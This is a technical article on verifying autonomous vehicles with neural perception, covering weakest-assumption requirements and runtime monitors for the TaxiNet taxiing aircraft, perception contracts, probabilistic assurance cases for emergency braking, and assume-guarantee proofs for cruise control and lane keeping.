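| Estimated offset | Estimated heading: left | Estimated heading: straight | Estimated heading: right |
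|---|---|---|---|
| Left of centre | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centred | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right of centre | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

The model of the aircraft's motion is just as coarse. An aircraft that is pointing straight ahead and turns left moves one range to the left and then points left. If it then goes straight on, it moves another range to the left. If it turns right instead, it points straight ahead again without moving sideways. The model enters an error state when the aircraft moves beyond the outermost range or turns further in the direction it already points.

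With perfect estimates the model never reaches an error state, so the controller's logic is sound. Păsăreanu and colleagues then let the estimates take any value at any time, which covers errors from bad light, unfamiliar taxiways and deliberate attacks without modeling any of them.

### The weakest assumption

The weakest assumption for a component M and a property P is the condition A such that, for any component N, M and N together satisfy P if and only if N satisfies A. Here M is the controller and the aircraft, and N is any camera with any network. In the set notation used earlier, A is P ∪ ¬M, because M ∩ N ⊆ P exactly when N ⊆ P ∪ ¬M. A stricter requirement would reject some networks that are safe in this system, and a looser one would admit some that are unsafe.

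That formula is not yet a usable requirement. The developer's side sees only the events that pass between the two halves of the system, which are updates of the aircraft's true position and the network's estimates, and it controls only the estimates. The algorithm, which adapts one that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published in 2002, takes this into account in five steps:

1. Combine the controller and the aircraft with the error state, and hide every event that does not cross the interface, such as the steering commands.
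2. Work backwards from the error state. If a hidden event or an update of the true position leads from some state to an error, mark that state as an error too.
3. Determinise the result. Once some events are hidden, the same visible sequence can lead to several states, so merge them into one. If any of them is an error, the merged state is an error.
4. Complete it by adding a harmless "sink" state for every event that the system never produces at that point, so that the requirement doesn't restrict those events.
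5. Remove the error state and every transition into it. The sequences that remain are the ones the network may produce.

The second step correctly assigns responsibility for a failure to the estimate that led to it, because the network can't stop the controller from acting on an estimate it has already given. The network can't control the aircraft's position either, so the step must also propagate over position updates. Otherwise, a network could formally meet the requirement by not reading a position that would lead to a failure.

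### Mistakes that do no harm

Take an aircraft well to the right of the centre line and pointing further right. If the network reports "centred, straight", the controller commands straight ahead and the model aircraft leaves the taxiway. The backward step carries the error from the taxiway's edge to the command and from there to the estimate, which thus becomes forbidden in this position. A command to turn right is also fatal. Only a left turn is safe, and the first table shows three estimates that produce one. In the units of the network's output, the derived requirement is that whenever the true offset is between 2.7 and 8 m and the true heading between 11.66 and 35 degrees, the network must report one of these:

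- the correct ranges for both;
- the correct heading range, with the offset reported as centred;
- the correct offset range, with the heading reported as straight.

Suppose the aircraft is 5 m to the right and points 20 degrees to the right. An estimate of 1 m and 20 degrees is harmless, and so is an estimate of 5 m and 0 degrees. But an estimate of 1 m and 0 degrees, which combines the two errors, sends the aircraft off the taxiway. A developer who tested offset and heading separately, each against its own error limit, could miss this.

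In general, the size of an error is a poor guide to whether an estimate meets the requirement. If the true values are 2.8 m and 11.8 degrees, an estimate of 2.6 m and 11.6 degrees breaks the requirement, because both numbers fall on the wrong side of a boundary. In the talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu gave TaxiNet's average errors as 1.185 m and 7.86 degrees. Those averages don't show how often an estimate crosses a boundary, or in which direction, even though they look tolerable next to ranges more than 5 m and 23 degrees wide.

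The leniency depends on this particular controller. If the integrator changed the table of commands, different mistakes would be harmless, and a network that met the old requirement might fail the new one.

The coarse model also misses some unsafe behaviour. It treats an aircraft 7.9 m to the right of the centreline and pointing 10 degrees outwards as straight, so the modelled aircraft can continue ahead indefinitely without leaving the taxiway. A real aircraft would cross the 8 m limit within 0.6 m. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their guarantees as strong, meaning that they involve no probabilities. That description is correct for the model, but the integrator also has to show that the model describes the aircraft.

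### Size of the requirement

With three ranges each for offset and heading, the controller and aircraft together have 99 states, and the weakest assumption expressed in estimates alone has 7. With 101 offset ranges and the same three heading ranges, the system has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. Calculating that larger assumption took 81.5 seconds on a laptop. In both cases, the assumption has as many states as there are combinations of offset and heading that the model aircraft can reach. Three ranges each give nine combinations, but the aircraft can't be on the far left while pointing right, or the reverse, which leaves seven. An engineer can read a requirement with seven states, and Boeing was using the derived specifications to help decide what to require of the network.

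The algorithm may still fail on larger systems, for which Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest incremental methods such as the one in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* by Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003). In that method, a learning algorithm generates an assumption and a model checker tests it against both components. Each counterexample either helps refine the next assumption or reveals a real fault. The search can stop long before it reaches the weakest assumption, once it finds one that is strong enough for the first component and true of the second. However, testing an assumption against the second component requires a model of that component, and nobody has one for a camera and a large network.

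### What the network actually gets wrong

To see how a real network compares with the requirement, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from their industrial partner and counted how often each true range led to each estimate. Their published code contains the resulting error rates for offset and heading, and treats the two as independent. Multiplying them out gives the following:

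| True position | Safe commands | Estimate exactly right | Estimate leads to an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred, straight | Any | 65% | 0% |
| Centred, pointing left | Straight or right | 92% | 0.2% |
| Centred, pointing right | Straight or left | 50% | 10.4% |
| Left, straight | Straight or right | 22% | 1.4% |
| Left, pointing left | Right | 31% | 2.9% |
| Right, straight | Straight or left | 41% | 12.1% |
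| Right, pointing right | Left | 31% | 25.7% |

The network is least accurate when the aircraft is on the left and pointing straight ahead. Only 22 per cent of its estimates are correct there, but nearly all of the mistakes are harmless. When the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, a quarter of the estimates would take the model aircraft into an error. The developer should collect more training images for that position, a need that the accuracy score alone would not have revealed.

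### An obligation that nobody can prove

The algorithm handles only the half of the proof about the controller and the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that formally proving the camera and network meet the assumption is infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can describe mathematically how a camera turns every runway, cloud and shadow into pixels. They offer two substitutes for this proof.

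The first is to use the requirement as a test target. Each derived specification applies to a single image whose true position is known, so the developer can check whether the network's estimate for each image in a labelled collection is permitted. If the network passed on every possible image, the assumption would hold. A finite collection only measures how often the network fails on images of that kind, and the table shows that TaxiNet does fail. Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest training networks towards the more lenient target, which might make the distinctions that matter easier to learn, but they left this for later work.

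The second substitute is a runtime monitor. While the aircraft moves, the monitor follows the sequence of estimates through the assumption's seven states and aborts when an estimate has no permitted transition. A model checker confirmed that the model aircraft with this monitor never breaks either safety rule.

However, the monitor will eventually abort. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the probability of a violation for two versions of the network. In both cases it tended to 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. If the probability of a violation is p in every step, the probability of at least one in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 for any p above zero. In TaxiNet, p depends on the aircraft's position, but the aircraft keeps returning to positions where p is above zero. Given the error rates in the table, the monitor would stop an aircraft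 that starts on the centre line after about 15 steps on average. Păsăreanu said in the talk that the monitor is "safe but prevents the system to operate".

A violation need not lead to an accident, because the monitor intervenes before the controller has acted on the bad estimate. Even without a monitor, the result might be a heading of more than 35 degrees, which makes manoeuvring difficult but harms nobody by itself. One step of the coarse model can also represent several seconds of real motion. *GUARDIAN* (2026), a study of safety filters for attacked perception systems, simulates a taxiing aircraft that moves at 5 m/s and updates its steering every 0.1 s. At that speed, an aircraft 2.8 m to the right and pointing 12 degrees outwards would take about 5 seconds to reach the 8 m limit, which is enough time for about fifty new estimates. A single bad estimate would hardly matter, but a long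 run of them would. *GUARDIAN* includes a simulated attack on the perception system that makes the unprotected aircraft break its safety limits.

The guarantee also applies only until the monitor intervenes. In the model, the abort state has no exit, so nothing can go wrong afterwards. For a real aircraft, someone must still show that it can then stop safely or that a pilot can take over in time. Stopping is a reasonable response on a quiet taxiway but a much worse one for a car in the middle lane of a motorway. This is probably the study's weakest point, since its relevance to cars depends on the comparison with lane-keeping.

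### Monitoring without the true position

The monitor in this study sees only estimates. An assumption that also refers to the true position would normally be less strict, but the aircraft doesn't know its true position, which is why it has a network in the first place. (A second sensor might supply it, if the integrator is willing to rely on that sensor.)

When the monitor receives only the estimates, it must reject any estimate that would be dangerous in some position the aircraft might be in. In the algorithm, hiding the true positions makes the third step merge more states, and if any state in a merged group is an error, the whole group is treated as an error. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that removing events from the interface can never make the assumption more permissive.

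The TaxiNet model makes it hard to see how serious this can be. The modelled aircraft always starts centred and straight, and every command has exactly one outcome, so the monitor can work out the position from past estimates, in effect by dead reckoning. If a gust pushed the real aircraft sideways, the monitor would keep checking estimates against the wrong position.

Suppose instead that the aircraft might start either centred and straight or on the right and pointing right. Only a left turn is safe in both cases, so the monitor can accept only estimates that lead to a left turn. After the turn, the aircraft is either on the left and pointing left, where only a right turn is safe, or on the right and straight, where a right turn is unsafe. No estimate is acceptable in both cases, so the monitor must abort at the second step even if the network is perfect. A monitor with access to the true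 position would have let a perfect network continue from either start.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) offers an alternative to dead reckoning for tracking possible positions, using a version of the taxiing task with 15 states. It converts the network's scores for each image into a set of states chosen to contain the true one with a specified probability. A shield then permits only commands that are safe in every state in the set. This method does not rely on the history, but its guarantee is probabilistic and depends on new images resembling those used to calibrate the sets.

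### Perception contracts

A second line of work starts from the network's actual errors. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, build contracts that assign to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. A perception contract has to meet two conditions:

- conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's estimate lies in M(x);
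- correctness: if the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the vehicle stays within a chosen set of safe states.

The requirement derived for TaxiNet has the same form, and for the model it meets the correctness condition by construction. The derivation doesn't consider what networks can achieve, so there may be no network that conforms to the requirement. A perception contract has to be wide enough that an existing network conforms to it and narrow enough that the controller works correctly. If no such contract exists, the integrator can reduce the range of environments the contract has to cover, for example by excluding fog.

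Astorga and colleagues tried the method on lane tracking for an electric vehicle and on a farm robot that follows crop rows, and report that the contracts generalised well to test images recorded during monitoring. This is useful evidence, but it establishes conformance only empirically. The first condition here is the same obligation that Păsăreanu and colleagues couldn't discharge by proof.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses perception contracts while the vehicle drives. The true state x is unknown at that point, so the method inverts the contract. Given an estimate y, it takes the set of all states x that could have produced y, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. For a car that measures the gap to the vehicle ahead, this roughly means assuming the shortest gap compatible with the camera-based estimate. The car then slows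 down where the TaxiNet monitor would have aborted.

Miao and colleagues tested this correction in simulation on a cruise control that used two existing vision networks, in several kinds of weather. Of 45 scenarios in which the original system became unsafe, the correction kept 33 safe. The corrected drives took only 2.8 per cent longer on average, a small delay compared with that of a monitor that stops the vehicle every few steps. The other 12 scenarios stayed unsafe, which they attribute to a lack of conformance. They used another neural network to learn the backward contract from data, and the contract's set of possible states sometimes left out the true one, so the controller guarded against states the vehicle was not in.

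### When the light changes

Using the error rates from the 11,108 images assumes that each image is drawn independently from the same collection. On a real taxiway, a dark image is probably followed by another dark one. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and found that the network put the heading in the correct range for 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones.

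They then calculated how likely the aircraft was to stray too far from the centre line within 40 steps without a monitor, provided that it started centred and straight with a probability of at least 90 per cent. In the worst case the probability was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. With all images pooled, it was 0.307, a figure that describes neither day nor night. An integrator who received only the pooled error rates would have overestimated the danger by day about tenfold and badly underestimated it at night. Watson and colleagues also point out that a contract gives no measure of safety once the network fails to meet it, whereas their calculation still gives a probability. (The study of emergency braking below takes up how to combine such test evidence.)

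Lighting is therefore also an assumption, and it belongs in the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which a system is designed to work. Engineers often set the limits of this domain by judgement. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a type of perception contract to calculate the range of conditions in which a vision-based landing system remains stable. The developer would then tell the integrator in which conditions the network is good enough, which is the reverse of the TaxiNet arrangement.

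The integrator would still have to check whether the vehicle's operating environment falls within that range. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) note that earlier perception contracts offer no guarantee when the images differ from those used to build them. They record an interval for each error rate in the original environment and prove a minimum probability of safety for all rates within those intervals. In a new environment, they collect new data and estimate the probability that the error rates there lie within the intervals. The integrator can then discharge the assumption with a stated confidence, although the researchers have so far shown this only in two simple simulations, of a vehicle following waypoints and a car climbing a hill.

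The method calculates a separate confidence for each position of the vehicle. Peper and colleagues recommend taking the median, because positions with little data would otherwise lower the result. Half of the positions may then have a lower confidence than the one reported. A well-steered taxiing aircraft is seldom far to one side and pointing outwards, so that position is likely to have little data, and it is where TaxiNet's mistakes were most dangerous.

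## Emergency braking with sensors from several suppliers

A vehicle maker rarely has the same kind of evidence for every part of a car. It may have a mathematical proof about a short piece of its own code, a supplier's promise about a radar, and only test results for a neural network. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines all of these into one figure for the whole vehicle, and tests it on automatic emergency braking.

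In the example, a carmaker has to convince a regulator that its car stays a minimum distance behind the car in front, in at least a stated share of cases and with a stated confidence. It buys three distance sensors. The radar's supplier guarantees accurate readings if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's supplier guarantees them if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a neural network, comes with no guarantee, though the maker expects it to work well. As the integrator, the maker is responsible for the car's behaviour in all conditions that the suppliers' guarantees don't cover.

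### Three readings and their median

The car's software uses the median of the three readings. The median of three numbers lies between any two of them, so when the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 m of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. Suppose the true distance is 30 m, the radar reads 30.1 m and the laser reads 29.9 m. A camera reading of 12 m gives a median of 29.9 m, and a camera reading of 80 m gives 30.1 m. When the weather is dry and the car ahead is wide enough, the integrator can therefore prove that the estimate is accurate without knowing anything about the network. Nobody managed this for TaxiNet, which had no other sensors to fall back on.

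In other conditions, the network's accuracy matters. If a narrow car makes the radar greatly overestimate the distance while the laser is right, the median is the larger of the laser's and the camera's readings, so if the camera also overestimates, its error carries into the median. In the study's model, a failing radar always reads too long and a failing laser too short, so if both fail, the camera's reading is the median. This assumption is generous, because if both failed in the same direction, the median would be wrong even when the camera was right.

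The estimate goes to the control system, which contains an ordinary controller and a shield. The shield orders full braking whenever the estimated distance is no more than a buffer distance plus 0.1 m. The sensor may overestimate the distance by at most 0.1 m, so the shield always brakes by the time the true distance has fallen to the buffer. This guarantee relates the brake command directly to the true distance, without reference to the estimate.

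Pacti, an open-source program for calculating with contracts, automates this kind of elimination. It relaxes the combined contract until only the system's outer variables remain, as *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) explains. *Pacti* (2023), the paper that introduced the program, argues that earlier tools scaled badly because they allowed contracts to refer to more than a component's inputs and outputs. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) explains that Pacti can also find the contract a missing part would have to meet, given contracts for the whole system and the existing parts. An integrator could use this to write a requirement for the camera, which Vin and colleagues leave without one.

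Pacti works with linear inequalities, but the step from braking to keeping one's distance involves nonlinear arithmetic. Vin and colleagues therefore proved that step by hand in Lean 4, a program that checks every line of a mathematical proof.

### Contracts that hold most of the time

The distance estimate is sometimes wrong in snow, so nobody can prove that it is accurate there. Vin and colleagues therefore let a contract hold with probability p at confidence c.

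The probability p means that the guarantee is true or the assumption false in at least a fraction p of runs. These runs are generated from the integrator's description of traffic situations in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. The confidence level accounts for the tester seeing only a sample of runs, which may happen to contain unusually few failures. At 99.9 per cent confidence, a tester who repeated the whole exercise many times would overstate p in at most one repetition out of a thousand.

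If a contract holds with probability p in each run, it holds in all n independent runs with probability pⁿ. When no run fails, the tester reports the p at which pⁿ equals 1 − c, where c is the confidence level. The study's second example, an inspection drone, had no failures in 1,752 runs, which at 99.9 per cent confidence gives a p of 0.001^(1/1752), or 99.61 per cent. When some runs fail, the tester uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard formula from 1934. A proved contract holds with probability 1 and needs no confidence level.

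This is one answer to whether engineers can soundly extend testing from single properties to contracts, a question that *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) left open. It also partly answers the objection by Watson and colleagues that contracts provide no measure of safety once a component breaks them. But, as with any contract, a run outside the assumption counts as a success. A contract whose assumption holds in one run out of ten therefore holds with probability 0.9 even if its guarantee is false every time the assumption holds.

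The alternative is to put the probabilities inside the contract, as *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) does. A contract might then assume that a sensor is accurate with probability 0.95 and guarantee that the car keeps its distance with probability 0.9. This makes everyone state how often each condition must hold, but someone still has to check whether it holds that often.

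### Two rules for combining probabilities

Suppose the distance estimate is accurate with probability p₁ and the brakes perform as stated with probability p₂. The car relies on both. In the worst case the two failures never coincide, and the probability of at least one is (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂). The combined contract therefore holds with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, which matters because one snowstorm can both blind a laser sensor and lengthen the braking distance. But the failure probabilities add up, so twenty parts guaranteed at 99 per cent each give a guarantee of only 80 per cent for the whole system.

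The other rule, called the weak merge, is new in *ScenicProver*. It joins two contracts for the same component that cover different conditions. Let A stand for the suppliers' conditions, p₁ for the probability that the estimate is accurate when A holds, and p₂ for the probability when it doesn't. Overall, the estimate is accurate with probability at least

p₁ · P(A) + p₂ · (1 − P(A)),

where P(A) is the share of runs in which A holds. Strictly, the merged contract promises only that one guarantee or the other is true. That costs nothing here, since both contracts guarantee the same accuracy.

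If p₁ has been proved to be 1, the tool doesn't need P(A) in advance. It draws a random scene and checks whether the weather and the width of the car in front meet the suppliers' conditions. If both do, it counts the run as a success without simulating it, so it simulates only the other runs. This shortcut works only if the opening scene determines whether the conditions hold throughout the run, so the rain can't start halfway through.

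### What was proved, tested and assumed

ScenicProver prints its result as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, of the kind that engineers already use to certify aircraft. The argument has the form of a tree, in which a reader can trace the figure for the whole car down to individual proofs, tests and assumptions. For the braking system these are:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
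| The filter outputs the median of the three readings | Proved in Lean |
| The shield brakes fully when the estimate is at most the buffer plus 0.1 m | Proved in Lean |
| The component contracts together imply that the car keeps its distance | Proved in Lean, with Pacti for the simpler steps |
| The estimate is accurate outside the suppliers' conditions | Tested: at least 93.34% at 99.9% confidence |
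| The radar is accurate behind a wide enough car | Assumed |
| The laser is accurate without rain or snow | Assumed |
| The speedometer is exact | Assumed |
| Full braking takes a fixed amount off the speed in each time step | Assumed: at least 99% at 99.9% confidence |
| The lead car never brakes harder than the car itself can | Assumption of the final contract |
| The car starts from standstill, with a gap larger than the buffer | Assumption of the final contract |

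The integrator has proofs for its own short pieces of code but relies on unproven assumptions for almost everything physical. The calculation treats the two sensor guarantees as certain because the sensors would have to meet their own regulations. The 99 per cent for the brakes is a placeholder that could be replaced with a figure from outside tests.

The last two lines contain conditions on traffic that no supplier can guarantee. The final contract also limits both cars to a speed of 5.4, about 19 km/h if the unit is metres per second. If 2 per cent of drives fall outside these conditions, the share of drives in which the car keeps its distance could be 2 percentage points below the contract's figure.

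### Eight hours of simulation

The suppliers' conditions covered 35 per cent of the scenario space, and that part needed no testing. Vin and colleagues compared this method with one that ignored the suppliers' guarantees and tested under all conditions. Both bounds for the whole car have a confidence of 99.8 per cent:

| Testing time | Tests under all conditions | With suppliers' guarantees |
|---|---|---|
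| 1 minute | 27.87% | 49.12% |
| 15 minutes | 82.62% | 93.27% |
| 1 hour | 90.49% | 93.10% |
| 8 hours | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last line applies the first combination rule. With the suppliers' guarantees, the distance estimate was accurate with a probability of at least 95.59 per cent, and adding 99 for the brakes and subtracting 100 gives 94.59. Without the guarantees, the figure for the estimate was 92.55 per cent, which gives 91.55. Longer testing would hardly raise the bound. The estimate was accurate in 96.43 per cent of the runs counted, so with 99 per cent for the brakes, the bound can't rise much above 95.4 per cent.

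Neither figure is near what a road vehicle needs, since even the better one allows a failure in more than one run out of twenty. However, a run could fail without a collision, because the simulations checked the distance estimate rather than the distance itself. A single reading that was 0.2 m too long counted as a failure even if the car stopped with room to spare.

This is also true of the comparison method, which Vin and colleagues describe as testing the system as a monolith. The assurance case in their appendix shows that they tested the perception system and then added the same proofs and the same 99 per cent for the brakes. A test that recorded whether the car kept its distance might have given a better bound than either method. If none of the 3,594 runs counted in the comparison had ended too close to the lead car, the bound would have been about 99.8 per cent. Dividing the work would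 still help whenever the developer retrains the camera network.

The study also did not include a neural network. The model simulates the camera by adding a little random noise to the true distance, and its radar and laser are similarly simple. The tool can use realistic sensors from other simulators, but these results provide no evidence about how a camera that uses a neural network behaves.

### Two estimates that should agree

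The published test counts give reason to doubt the improvement. In the first test, which covered all conditions, the distance estimate was inaccurate in 220 of 3,594 runs, or 6.1 per cent. In the second, which covered only conditions outside the suppliers' guarantees, the estimate should have been worse, but it was inaccurate in 197 of 3,643 runs, or 5.4 per cent. If the guarantees held in the simulator, every inaccurate estimate in the first test would have come from the 65 per cent of runs outside the suppliers' conditions. At the second test's rate, those runs would have produced about 126 inaccurate estimates, not 220.

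The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The simulated radar or laser may have broken its guarantee in about 7 per cent of the runs that the guarantees covered. The better figure would then count failures as successes, because nobody simulated those runs. The two tests may instead have differed in some other way, although the assurance cases list the same scenario file for both. Vin and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

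Of the 3 points by which the bound improved, only about half a point comes from the larger number of runs. The rest comes from the higher success rate, so much depends on whether the guarantee is true. An integrator could check this by simulating only a few hundred of the skipped runs. At a failure rate of 7 per cent, 300 of them should contain about 21 failures, but if the guarantee is true, there should be none.

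### After the car is on the road

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from the study. The integrator has calculated a bound with the weak merge rule, and then one of its inputs turns out to be wrong:

| Situation | P(A) | p₁ | p₂ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As calculated before sale | 0.35 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9675 |
| Only 10% of real driving meets the suppliers' conditions | 0.10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.955 |
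| The suppliers' guarantee fails in a tenth of the cases it covers | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9325 |

The bound on the failure rate rises from 3.25 to 4.5 per cent in the second line and to 6.75 per cent in the third, although the network and all other software are unchanged.

Different parties are at fault in the two cases. The suppliers never promised dry weather or wide cars. The integrator chose the scenarios, so if it sells the car in a rainy city full of motorcycles, the overestimate of P(A) is its own mistake. A sensor that reads wrongly in dry weather behind a wide car is the supplier's breach, but it was the integrator that vouched for the whole car to the regulator. (Whether it can recover its losses from the supplier is a legal question, treated below.)

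The integrator could check both inputs while customers drive. A log of the weather and the widths of the cars ahead would show the real P(A), but if the camera measures the widths, the argument depends on the network again. The integrator could check the guarantees by comparing two sensors. If each is within 0.1 m of the true value, they can differ by at most 0.2 m, so a larger difference under the suppliers' conditions means that at least one guarantee is false. The comparison can't identify which one, and it would miss an error that both sensors share.

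### Is the evidence independent?

Vin and colleagues assume that all pieces of evidence are independent, and use this assumption only to multiply confidence levels. In the braking study, it barely changes the result. Multiplying gives 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001, while combining the confidence levels by the same rule as the probabilities, which doesn't require independence, gives 0.999 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.998. The assumption matters more in a large assurance case with weak evidence. Ten pieces at 95 per cent confidence each give 60 per cent by multiplication but only 50 per cent without the assumption.

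A more serious difficulty is that p₁ and p₂ must describe the same driving conditions. The 99 per cent for the brakes has to hold over the same mix of weather as the sensor tests, including rain and snow. A brake supplier that tested on a dry track has measured the probability for different conditions. Confidence levels also account only for random sampling error. If the simulator is wrong, every test that used it is wrong in the same direction, and more runs do not correct the error.

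In a footnote, Vin and colleagues limit their result to the simulated system and leave the difference between simulator and road for later work. That difference lowers the bound by the same amount. For example, if the kinds of drive that are more common on the road have a combined share 5 percentage points higher there than in the simulator, the true probability may be as low as 89.59 per cent. Simulators can differ from the road in this way. In the highway controller's simulator, other cars hardly ever braked hard. Peper and colleagues' method of collecting new data in the new environment might help.

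### Failures per run and failures per hour

A percentage of runs is hard for a regulator to interpret, because the length and difficulty of a run depend on whoever wrote the scenario. *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* (Hampus and Nyberg, 2024) starts from requirements that refer to operating time. Its theory covers continuous time and general probability distributions, whereas a run in ScenicProver is a finite sequence of time steps. In related work, Hampus and Nyberg note that many safety specifications are meant to limit the probability of an undesired event within some period, for example by requiring a probability below 0.05 of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours.

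They supply rules for proving that the component requirements together imply the system requirement, and they also use emergency braking as their example. An engineer using these rules has to derive any independence between two quantities. The rules don't establish whether a given camera meets its requirement, so an integrator would also need tests like those of Vin and colleagues.

Comparing the two kinds of figure requires an extra assumption about how often dangerous situations arise. If a car meets one situation like the simulated ones per hour of driving, and its failures are independent, it can fail in at most about one in 195,000 situations and still satisfy the 10,000-hour requirement. The better bound in the braking study allows a failure in one in 18 situations.

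Testing alone would require about 1.3 million runs without a failure to show the lower rate at 99.9 per cent confidence. At the study's speed, those runs would take roughly four months of computing, which is feasible for a vehicle maker. But the maker would also have to show that the simulator matches the road to within a few parts in a million, which computing cannot establish.

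## Cruise control and lane keeping that depend on each other

The rule for combining two proofs requires one component to satisfy the other's assumption whatever the other does. Adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, which many cars have, can't meet this requirement. Cruise control sets the speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, while lane keeping steers. Lane keeping can't guarantee that it will keep the car in its lane through a bend at every speed, and cruise control can't guarantee a safe speed in the bend without an assumption about how sharply lane keeping will steer.

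In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) wrote a contract for each function and checked seven controllers, only one of which was a neural network. They checked the controllers' C++ code itself and assumed perfect sensors. Nenchev was at BMW at the time, and the co-authors were at the University of York.

### A contract for each function

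Cruise control chooses an acceleration. Lane keeping chooses a curvature κ, which is one divided by the radius of the path, so a bend with a radius of 50 m has a curvature of 0.02 per metre. In a bend, the tyres' grip has to supply the sideways force, which limits the speed v to

v ≤ √(μg/|κ|),

where μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road and g is 9.81 m/s². With the study's μ of 0.8, the limit for a 50-metre bend is 19.8 m/s (71 km/h). Nenchev and colleagues make cruise control responsible for this limit:

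| | Cruise control | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses | An acceleration from −4 to 2 m/s² | A curvature from −0.15 to 0.15 per metre |
| Assumes about the other function | The curvature stays within its range | The speed stays between 1 and 130 km/h |
| Assumes about the road and traffic | The lead car's acceleration stays between −2 and 1 m/s² | The road's direction stays within 0.1 radians of a reference |
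| Guarantees | A gap of at least 5 m and 0.8 s, and a speed within the range and the limit for the bend | The car stays within 2 m of the lane's centre |

Some of these figures are lenient. The contract excludes emergency stops, in which the lead car brakes much harder than 2 m/s². In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 2 m off centre has its middle 25 cm over the line.

### Checking one step of the code

For each function, Nenchev and colleagues calculated a safe set, the largest set of states that the car can always stay within using permitted commands. It serves the same purpose as the invariant in the highway study. The cruise control set shrinks as the bend gets sharper, and the lane keeping set shrinks as the speed rises, so they calculated ten cruise control sets for different curvatures and thirteen lane keeping sets for different speeds.

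They then used CBMC, a program that checks every path through code up to a fixed number of loop repetitions. It searches for a state inside the safe set from which the controller's command leads out of the set 0.2 seconds later. If no such state exists, checking this single step proves safety for a drive of any length.

The neural network was a cruise controller trained on recorded driving and simulated trials. It had only 30 hidden neurons, but CBMC did not return an answer within an hour, so Nenchev and colleagues split the check into three parts. They ran the code with the real network on two selected states, checked the surrounding code with a three-neuron substitute, and then checked the real network with Marabou, a neural network verifier.

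| Controller | Function | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Cruise control | Failed | 3.0 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Cruise control | Failed | 5.1 |
| Model-predictive | Cruise control | Passed | 6.1 |
| Neural network | Cruise control | Failed | 21.4 |
| Proportional-integral | Lane keeping | Failed | 2.5 |
| Geometric | Lane keeping | Failed | 4.9 |
| Model-predictive | Lane keeping | Passed | 7.8 |

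A failure means the controller can let the car leave the safe set, which need not cause a crash. The network failed in a case where the lead car braked and the gap was short. The network braked almost as hard as it was allowed to, but not hard enough. The geometric controller passed after its designers' tuning parameter was doubled.

A model-predictive controller uses a model of the car to plan several steps ahead, then carries out the first step. Both model-predictive controllers use the same limits and equations of motion as the proof, so it isn't surprising that they passed, and this isn't evidence that the equations describe a real car. None of the pairs that passed includes a neural network.

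### Two promises that prove nothing

Even if both controllers pass, it doesn't follow automatically that the car is safe with both switched on. Suppose that their developers have proved these promises:

- Lane keeping: if the speed never exceeds the limit, the car never leaves its lane.
- Cruise control: if the car never leaves its lane, the speed never exceeds the limit.

A car can speed up and run off the road without violating either contract, because each controller's guarantee applies only when its assumption holds, and here both assumptions fail. Both proofs can therefore be correct without ruling this out.

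The standard repair is to attach a time to each promise:

- Lane keeping: if the speed has been within the limit at every step up to n, the car is in its lane at step n + 1.
- Cruise control: if the car has been in its lane at every step up to n, the speed is within the limit at step n + 1.

If both conditions hold at step 0, the two promises ensure that they hold at step 1, then at step 2, and so on for the whole drive. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) traces this use of induction over time to Misra and Chandy's 1981 work. Its tool for checking computer networks includes an explicit time in each assumption, so nobody has to decide which component to prove first.

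The induction needs a valid starting state. If a driver switches on lane keeping when the car is already going too fast for the bend, the promises do not cover what happens afterwards.

The proof also needs a delay in the circular dependency between the two functions. If lane keeping's guarantee relied on the speed at the same step, and cruise control's guarantee relied on the lane position at that step, both guarantees could fail at once without either function violating its contract. A delay on one side is enough, because the proof can then take the two functions in a fixed order within each step. Digital controllers usually provide this delay, since they calculate a command from earlier measurements and hold it until the next step. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) develops the theory for a general form of Moore machine. In an ordinary Moore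 machine, the output depends on the stored state and not directly on the current input.

*Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) handles a similar circular dependency between two controllers. It requires that as long as one controller can still keep its guarantee, the other's assumption can hold for one more step. It checks the starting state separately.

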